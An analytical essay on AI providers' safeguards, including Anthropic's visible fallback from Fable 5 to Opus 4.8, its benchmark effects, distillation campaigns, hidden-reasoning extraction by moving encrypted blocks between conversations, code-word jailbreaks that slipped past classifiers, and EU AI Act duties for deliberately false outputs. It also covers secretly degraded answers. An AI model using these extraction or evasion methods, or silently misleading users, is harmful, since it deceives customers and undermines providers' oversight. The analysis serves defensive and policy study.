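Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, comparing their test results shows roughly how much performance customers lose to the visible safeguards. The table gives percentage scores from Anthropic's revised system card. The first two tests consist of real software problems. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands, and OSWorld tests whether it can operate a computer.

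| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

On three of the four tests, the safeguards make hardly any difference. On Terminal-Bench, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 5.3 percentage points on this test, but Fable 5 beats it by only 1.6. A customer who chose Fable 5 for this kind of work would lose about 70% of the improvement over the older, cheaper model.

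Anthropic ran 89 tasks five times each, or 445 trials, so about 93 of them fell back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguards had no effect on the other trials, the average score on those 93 was about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's would have been. Some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance, since it amounts to only about 16 successful trials. Anthropic does not say which detector interrupted the trials. The results do not measure the hidden degradation, because they come from a version that uses this fallback.

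The safeguards block Fable 5 from doing some work entirely. ProgramBench tests whether a model can reconstruct a program from its compiled form, a skill also useful for finding security weaknesses. Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%. Anthropic published no separate result for Fable 5 because its cyber detector blocks the test's central task.

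False positives annoy users even when the fallback is visible. One user who replied to Anthropic's statement complained that after every automatic switch he had to stop the answer, select Fable 5 again and retry. Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### How outside evaluators scored a model that was sometimes another model

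Independent testers had to decide what to do when Fable 5 refused a question or Opus 4.8 answered it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes their different solutions.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. It counted those answers as Fable 5's, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place. The score fairly measures what a customer with fallback enabled receives, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

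Vals AI, another testing company, published one score that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On its overall index the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when the fallback answers counted, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when they did not. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 of the questions credited to Fable 5.

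Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 halfway through. It therefore separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 22.0% overall, compared with 23.8% and 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 22.8% figure is a better guide to what Fable 5 can do, but it leaves out the tasks that triggered a detector, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

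The fallback was officially visible, but Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer itself. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, and a company that built a product on Claude Code would have to do the same before it could tell its own customers.

None of these methods would work with silent degradation. The evaluator would have a single score, with no refusals to count and no log to search, and could not tell whether the safeguard had affected any of the answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics feared the secrecy would prevent academic researchers from testing the model properly. One developer who replied to Anthropic's statement said the reversal meant that testers could now sort their results by the model that had produced each answer.

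Given the estimate of 0.03%, most ordinary tests would probably have been unaffected by the hidden safeguard. Results on AI research itself were most at risk. Governments and safety researchers want to know how much a new model can speed up AI development, the ability that worried Anthropic. An outsider who tried to measure this on Fable 5 would have tested the weakened version and could have reported that the model was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. METR tested the model for Anthropic before release and reported on this question, but most researchers did not have such access.

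### Later changes to the detectors

Anthropic has since tried to reduce false positives, at least in the areas it has published about. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the release for everyone else. It knew many legitimate biologists would have to use a weaker model in the meantime. Because the fallback was visible, they could at least see when this happened and plan around it.

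The improvement was not steady. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 during the summer. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to US export restrictions and reports that the model came back with tighter limits on risky coding and cybersecurity requests. The article also says the model's score on one set of tests has dropped about ten points since June. AInauten took this figure from another website, so it is weak evidence of how much customers lost.

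Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards with a later version, Fable 5.1. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but not every interruption is a false positive. Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Some of the reduction therefore probably comes from allowing work that the old safeguards blocked on purpose, rather than from recognising harmless requests more accurately.

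Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the detector for frontier language-model development. Users can now see when it flags them and report mistakes, but outsiders still can't tell how often it is wrong.

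## Blocking, hiding and rerouting instead of misleading

A provider can also resist copying and misuse without giving false answers. It can refuse suspicious requests, hide the model's reasoning, pass requests to a weaker model or make answers more expensive to collect. Most of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced against distillation in 2026 are of this kind. These measures still have drawbacks for legitimate users, but a customer who gets a refusal or a notice at least knows to look elsewhere.

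### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). One of DeepSeek's methods was to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces reasoning to train on even if the provider hides the original trace.

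Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread the requests over many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Across all three campaigns, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach. Individual requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which a real analyst might also send. The copying becomes apparent only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A detector that checks each query separately, like the one in Adaptive Misinformation, would have little chance of distinguishing the copier from the analyst.

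Google and OpenAI reported similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors and said it had countered frequent extraction attempts. These accounts indicate the scale of the problem for Google but not how its countermeasures affected ordinary customers.

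Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that all three American companies regard such copying as a breach of contract, because its purpose is to train competing models. A copier may therefore pay the full price and send the same prompts as a legitimate user, and differ only in how they use the answers.

In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Altered reasoning traces have the same aim but have rarely achieved it in published tests. The measures Anthropic described in October mostly restrict who can obtain the reasoning.

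### How copiers obtained hidden reasoning

When a model's reasoning is hidden from customers, the model still needs it later in the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next message. The model can read the block but the customer can't, and OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning.

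A copier can read encrypted reasoning without breaking the encryption, by inserting a block of it from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write it out. Tom's Hardware describes an August 2026 paper in which researchers did this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the encrypted reasoning of a provider's best model to one of the same provider's weaker models, which wrote it out in plain text. The same attacks no longer worked after the providers had acknowledged the report.

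Others tried it on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI eventually linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

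### Anthropic's October measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the methods into three groups, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives more detail on each:

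- **Limits on moving reasoning.** Older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning produced by newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed.
- **A two-stage classifier.** It looks for direct and indirect attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate the model's earlier reasoning into another language.
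- **Penalties for repeated attempts.** Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. It also limits usage and, since 24 September, charges for some of the requests it blocks.

None of these measures changes the content of an answer, but they cost the provider sales. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. A provider that secretly gave copiers bad answers could keep charging them, so being honest means giving up revenue, a loss that research on misleading outputs seldom includes.

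Anthropic itself estimates that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted on its platform fell by 90% to 99%. KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has checked this estimate, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. The estimate probably also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic's detectors missed. The range is wide as well, since a 90% reduction leaves copiers with ten times as much as a 99% reduction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

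### What a false-positive rate of 0.1% means

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as claiming "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%" for its safety system. Neither that report nor the coverage in The Tribune, KultureGeek and Radar Digital specifies whether this is a share of requests, conversations or accounts. A share of requests seems most likely, because the classifier blocks requests and Anthropic charges for each one.

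The unit strongly affects who bears the errors. The table assumes a million legitimate requests, with 20 per conversation and 500 per account, and uses 0.1% as the upper limit.

| Unit of the 0.1% rate | Wrongly flagged, at most | How the harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000 requests | Scattered interruptions, if the errors are independent |
| Conversation | 50 conversations | Up to 20 requests lost in each |
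| Account | 2 accounts | Up to 500 requests lost in each |

If the provider blocks everything in a wrongly flagged conversation or account, customers lose 1,000 requests in each of the three cases, but in the last case all 1,000 come from two customers.

Even scattered errors matter to people who use a model as an agent, because an agent may send a hundred requests to complete one task. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. The classifier would probably block requests from a maths teacher's tutoring program that repeatedly asks Claude to explain how it reached an answer more often than requests from someone translating menus.

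The rate also doesn't show what share of blocked requests come from copiers. In the earlier Adaptive Misinformation example, where one request in 1,000 was hostile, a rate of 0.1% meant about half of the flagged requests were legitimate. During a large campaign, that share would be much smaller.

Charging for blocked requests makes repeated probing expensive, but a wrongly flagged customer can pay and get nothing. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures false positives below 0.1%. At that limit, it could still charge for up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Refunding customers whose appeals succeed would remove most of the unfairness and still make copiers pay.

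The classifier's error rate also doesn't cover account bans. A ban within two hours can stop a campaign before it has collected much, but it leaves little time to check whether each account belongs to the network. One mistaken ban could be far more expensive for a business that depends on Claude than a thousand scattered refusals.

### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a larger improvement on a different measure. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

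According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the attacks came from six models, which adapted their attempts to the system's replies. In a second test, they tried to extract the reasoning behind the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both tests compare two versions of the model as well as two sets of safeguards.

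A success rate of 0.2% can still yield many traces if nobody stops the attacker. If that rate applied to each request separately, the 16,000 extraction requests that OpenAI saw in July would have produced about 32 traces, compared with about 8,600 at the old rate. A campaign of 13 million requests would still produce about 26,000. This is presumably why OpenAI also looks for coordinated groups of accounts, and it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of them every week this year.

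The success rates don't measure how the defence affects legitimate users. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning while continuing to explain things that people legitimately ask about. These requests are hard to tell apart, because a student who wants an explanation and a copier who wants training data can both write "show me how you got that". A model that refused every such request would score perfectly on OpenAI's extraction tests but would be a bad tutor. OKdiario's detailed account of the post mentions no measurement of wrongful refusals.

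#### How much the hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

OpenAI also tested how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's full reasoning. It trained two copies of the same student on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning traces, and the other saw only the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see.

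After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better. OKdiario reports that after further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and that with less computation, the student trained on the customers' view did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills.

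This result should lower expectations of what hiding reasoning achieves. A copier who obtains no hidden reasoning still has the answers, summaries and tool use, which were sometimes better training material in this experiment. Cutting extraction by 99% therefore doesn't make the copy 99% worse. To withhold those too, a provider would have to stop selling answers, at least to copiers, which again raises the problem of telling copiers from customers.

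### What customers lose when the reasoning is hidden

A summary is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how a model approached a problem, but not for auditors and programmers who need to check individual steps. A summary may also omit the model's doubts, just as TARS deletes doubts from reasoning traces. Unlike with TARS, though, the customer knows the text is a summary and can treat it with caution.

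The customer also pays for reasoning he can't see. According to its documentation, Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate even when it doesn't return their text. If a model uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning for a 200-token answer, the customer pays for 3,200 and can read 200. He can't check whether the model used the other 3,000 to work on his problem or to repeat itself. According to spinchange's *anthropic adaptive thinking*, an unofficial set of notes on the documentation, Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary by default and Opus 4.7 returns no reasoning text, at the same price. Returning no reasoning text also lets the visible answer start sooner, so preventing copying isn't the only reason to withhold it.

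#### Developers who edit a conversation

The new limits on moving reasoning have a less obvious drawback for the many programs that edit a conversation as it goes along. A developer may delete an old document to save money, correct an instruction or remove a tool the model no longer needs. These edits can look the same to the service as an attempt to insert stolen reasoning into a new conversation, because in both cases the encrypted block no longer matches what precedes it.

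According to Anthropic's explanation for customers, the API returns an error on the affected accounts if someone has changed the instructions, tools or messages before a block of reasoning. Developers can instead let the service discard the mismatched block and all the reasoning after it, according to Anthropic's technical documentation. The request then goes through, Anthropic doesn't charge for the discarded blocks, and the response lists them. If the mismatch arises because the developer switched to a model that may not read the reasoning, the service always discards the block.

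Discarding reasoning can make the next answer worse. Suppose a coding agent has spent an hour working out why a program crashes and ruled out two likely causes, without mentioning them in its visible messages. The developer then deletes an old log file from the conversation. The agent loses its reasoning from that point on and may investigate the same two causes again. But the developer can learn what happened from an error or a list of discarded blocks, then restore the log file or repeat the important findings in a new message.

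OpenAI has chosen a similar limit for GPT-6.2. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that if someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Neither this report nor OKdiario's mentions a notice to the developer. Without one, the developer could see the model losing context without knowing why. The answers would still be the model's honest attempts, but the developer would be in much the same position as a user affected by silent degradation.

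### Rerouting in Codex

When a flagged customer's requests are rerouted, he still gets answers, but not from the model he chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, describes rerouting in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

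The guide warns that the monitors may also catch security professionals and people whose work resembles theirs. A company's own tester may scan its network for weaknesses with the same commands as an intruder, and the commands don't show which of them has permission.

Rerouted users could find out from the API's request logs, which showed the model that had responded, or from a notice in the command-line version of Codex. At the time of the guide, only an early test version displayed this notice, and OpenAI promised to add it to its other versions within days. Until then, some users would have had to read a log to discover that they were using GPT-5.2. Anthropic's visible fallback on Fable 5 had a similar gap in Claude Code, which recorded switches in a separate log.

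OpenAI offered two remedies:

- A user who thought the rerouting was a mistake could report it with Codex's feedback command. This could help OpenAI improve the monitors, though the guide doesn't promise a reply or a deadline.
- A user who wanted GPT-5.3-Codex back could join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber by verifying his identity. Companies could apply for a whole team.

The second remedy gives the provider evidence about who sent a request, which better analysis of the request itself can't. A hospital's security team can show who it is, which an intruder who copies its wording can't easily do. But a volunteer who maintains free software under a pseudonym may not want to identify himself, and OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone.

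The early checks also applied to accounts rather than individual requests, so a developer flagged for one security task could apparently lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, which would limit each mistake to the task that caused it but lose some of the evidence that only a series of requests can provide.

OpenAI accepted greater disruption with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review a flagged action before the task continues, while through the API the task stops. An agent left running overnight may therefore stop hours before its user notices, which is annoying and possibly expensive.

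### What the detectors cost to run

All these measures except the limits on moving reasoning need a detector that reads a large amount of traffic. Checking everything with a second large model would be expensive, and the provider would probably pass the cost on to customers. Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers it uses against jailbreaks, mainly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

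The first version of the classifier read requests and answers separately. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Some attackers got past it by asking the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless when read without the request. A new classifier that read both together more than halved the number of successful attempts, but needed 50% more computation.

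Anthropic reduced the cost by checking most traffic with something much simpler. The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations that Claude has already produced while processing the text. If the sum is high enough, the service passes the exchange to a second stage, which combines the probe with the more powerful classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first flags a fraction f, the average extra cost is

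c₁ + f · c₂

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as generating an answer, the second stage uses 50%, and the probe flags 2% of exchanges. The average extra compute is then 0.1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimated for its real system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. By comparison, antidistillation sampling nearly halved a model's writing speed.

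With two stages, a false alarm in the first only triggers a second check, so the provider can make the first stage sensitive without refusing more customers. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 in a million. The first version's rate would have meant 3,800 refusals in a million. A defence that sent misleading answers could use the same two stages, but those 500 requests would get false answers instead of refusals.

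Treating customers better did not weaken security. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. But weapons questions may be easier to recognise than distillation, because their danger is usually in the content of a single exchange. A classifier for extraction attempts could therefore have higher costs and error rates.

### Proof of work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot, 2022) proposes a defence that gives everyone the true answer but requires some users' computers to do more work to get it. The defence adapts a method that can discourage spam, in which the sender's computer must solve a small puzzle before each message. This hardly delays someone writing to a friend but is a burden for someone sending a million advertisements.

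The service handles each query as follows:

1. It estimates how much the answer would reveal about the training data. It does this with a method called PATE, in which many models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the answer. If nearly all agree, the answer depends little on any particular record and reveals little. If they disagree, it reveals more.
2. It sends the customer's computer a string of characters, S, and a difficulty, k, which rises with the estimated leak.
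3. The computer looks for a second string, X, such that a hash of S and X together begins with at least k zeros. Nobody can predict which strings will work, so the only practical method is to try one X after another.
4. The service checks the solution, which takes a single calculation, and returns the answer.

When the hash is written in binary, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−k, so the computer needs about 2^k attempts on average. Each additional zero doubles the work, so seven more multiply it by 128. The provider can therefore make suspicious queries require far more computation by raising k slightly.

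In their experiments, Dziedzic and colleagues allowed a legitimate user's queries to take at most twice as long as without the defence, while an attack called CopyCat took 100 times as long. They also report that attackers found it difficult to change their queries to avoid the extra work.

Customers with unusual inputs fare much better under this defence than under Adaptive Misinformation. The models in the vote may well disagree about a rare melanoma, so the clinic's computer could get a hard puzzle. It would wait longer but still receive the classifier's real output, including any low confidence score that should prompt a referral. If the delay became a problem, the clinic would notice and could ask the provider for an exemption.

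The defence is much weaker against rich attackers. If an undefended service takes a tenth of a second per query, an attacker who needs 50,000 answers can finish in about 83 minutes. If each query takes 100 times as long, he needs almost six days on one computer, but still only about 83 minutes on 100 of them. A student might give up, but a company that trains large models has thousands of processors. If the puzzle's difficulty depends only on the query, an attacker with a good supply of ordinary inputs also does no more work per query than a customer does.

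Solving puzzles wastes electricity and would take longer on a customer's old phone than on a fast computer. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead require a waiting period or charge more for queries that reveal more. Customers who paid the higher price would still receive a true answer. Anthropic similarly charges for blocked requests, but customers receive no answer to them.

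## What laws and developers' own rules require

Providers have so far been largely free to choose whether to mislead suspected attackers or openly refuse them. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will restrict that choice for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. These systems will have to be accurate and resist attacks, but the articles on accuracy and transparency don't mention defences that make some answers wrong on purpose.

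### Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 15* sets requirements for the system, and *Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the deployer (both are on the European Commission's AI Act site). The table paraphrases the parts that matter most for misleading outputs.

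| Provision | What the text requires |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life |
| Article 15(3) | A declaration of accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| Article 15(5) | Where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and similar threats |
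| Article 13(1) | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Article 13(2) | Instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear |
| Article 13(3)(b) | The accuracy that deployers can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people |

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Article 15 doesn't define "confidentiality attacks" either. Recital 76, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, names membership inference as an attack on trained models, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Counting model extraction as a confidentiality attack is an interpretation, though a natural one, since extraction reveals a model that its owner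 wants to keep secret.

A provider could therefore argue that Article 15 encourages it to defend against copying. But the article does not rank security above accuracy, and other parts of the Act suggest that a provider can't freely trade one for the other. A system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but *Recital 77* (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) specifies that the accuracy and robustness requirements still apply.

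### Postponed dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

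Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear from the text whether adding a defence that returns false answers would count as a significant change. It probably would for a credit-scoring system, because the defence changes the scores some people receive.

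Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical instructions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
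| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026, with publication listed for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Draft |

The date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of new regulation, and the dates for the cybersecurity standard come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the finished standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. EN 18286 can help a provider organise its testing, but it is not the standard for measuring accuracy.

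The accuracy standard seems to be well behind. The German standards body DIN gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026 on its page *AI trustworthiness framework*. Luxembourg's official overview from July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, doesn't include the standard among the major drafts.

Haste may also leave some questions unanswered in the first versions of the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee can skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well, and would then deal with the comments in the next version. If the accuracy draft takes this route and someone asks how to count deliberately false answers, the committee might not answer until after publication.

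In the meantime, providers can consult the accuracy guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which is not legally binding.

### A credit-scoring system that returns false scores

Suppose a company sells credit scores to a bank and worries that someone will copy its model, so it uses a defence like Adaptive Misinformation, which gives false scores to unusual applications. Of 100,000 loan applications a year, 2,000 look unusual, many of them from people who have recently moved to the country or live on seasonal work.

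The system is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the law firm William Fry reads them as applying whatever else the system does. Annex III, as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. But copying a model isn't the kind of fraud a bank screens loan applicants for, so the company could hardly use this exemption.

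In this invented case, the true model correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay for 90% of the ordinary applications and 70% of the unusual ones. The model that produces the false scores is right for only 20%.

| Applications included in the test | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | On | 90.0% |
| All | Off | 89.6% |
| All | On | 88.6% |
| Unusual ones only | On | 20.0% |

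The defence gives 1,000 more people a wrong score each year but lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. The Act's articles don't address this situation directly, and the requirements don't apply yet, so the conclusions below about what the company must do are interpretations that no court has tested.

#### Whether the declared accuracy can exclude misled applicants

Article 15 requires the company to declare its accuracy levels and metrics, but doesn't prescribe a metric or a set of test cases. The company could therefore probably publish the 90% figure if it clearly stated that it covered only ordinary applications.

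The company could not safely present 90% as the accuracy of the whole system. Article 13 refers to the accuracy that the deployer can expect, and the bank can expect 88.6% because it will send every application it receives to the system. The company couldn't use 89.6% either, because that figure describes a system without the defence, which the bank isn't buying.

The bank can learn little about the people the defence affects, even from the 88.6% figure. Article 13 requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate", but separate results seem clearly appropriate when accuracy is 20% for a group that includes many recent migrants.

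Declaring the low figure would not necessarily make it lawful, because Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and the company would have to defend scores that are deliberately wrong four times out of five. Citing the high overall figure and the Act's requirement to protect against attacks would be a weak defence, because Article 15(5) requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances, and the bank is a known customer with a contract. The company could instead limit the bank's queries, or return no score for unusual applications and tell the bank to assess them by hand, which would deny a copier the true scores without misleading anyone.

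The requirement of consistent performance gives the bank only limited help. It covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the life of the system. A defence that gives the same application the same false score every time, and keeps its error rate steady from year to year, might not breach it.

#### Whether the company must tell the bank

Article 13 does not mention deliberately false outputs, but it requires the company to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy, and an unusual application is such a circumstance. It also requires the company to disclose foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and the company knows that a false score could lead a bank to refuse someone a loan unfairly. The article therefore most plausibly requires the company to disclose the defence and its effects, but not necessarily the exact threshold that triggers it.

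It is less certain whether the provider must mark each false score. Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain and doesn't require a warning with every output. But Article 13(1) requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its scores. If the bank knows that about 2% of the scores are false but not which ones, it can't properly interpret any single low score, and a loan officer can't tell which applications need another look.

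Marking the false scores as unusable would solve the bank's problem, but it would also help anyone trying to copy the model, as any notice would. The company might as well withhold those scores.

#### What a wrongly scored applicant can do

Suppose a nurse who moved to the country six months ago applies for a loan. The true model would have approved her, but the defence gives her a low score and the bank refuses.

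Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the deployer must, on request, explain the role that AI played and the main elements of the decision. The nurse would therefore seek an explanation from the bank, not from the company that falsified her score.

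If the company hasn't told the bank about the defence, the bank can only give her an explanation based on the false score. It might tell her that her short credit history counted against her, when the detector had flagged her application as unfamiliar and replaced a good score with a bad one. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but doesn't by itself entitle her to a new score or compensation.

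Data-protection law, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves in place, gives the nurse more protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected and can ask for human review of many fully automated decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The nurse might therefore have a claim against the scoring company as well as the bank. Whether a deliberately false score counts as inaccurate personal data is untested, though it seems that it should, and she would have to discover that the score was false before she could seek a correction.

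### Building on a general-purpose model

The Act covers general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5 in a separate chapter, with the main duties in Articles 53 and 55. These duties began to apply in August 2025, so the Digital Omnibus did not delay them. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Article 55 adds duties for the models that pose the greatest risks, such as testing them, reducing the risks and protecting against cyberattacks. Unlike Article 15, neither article requires the provider to declare an accuracy level.

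A company that uses such a model to read bank statements and produce credit scores becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then declare the accuracy of the whole system, including the part that depends on someone else's model. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, requires the company and the model's supplier to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully. The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

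The text doesn't mention hidden degradation. But a company can't declare an accuracy that the bank can expect if the supplier secretly weakens the model on some requests, so the necessary information should include any such safeguard. In practice, the company needs to know:

- which subjects trigger the safeguard, and whether its own requests could look similar
- whether a flagged request gets a refusal, an answer from another model or a weakened answer
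- whether the response indicates that this has happened, so that the company's software can record it
- how often it happens on requests like the company's own
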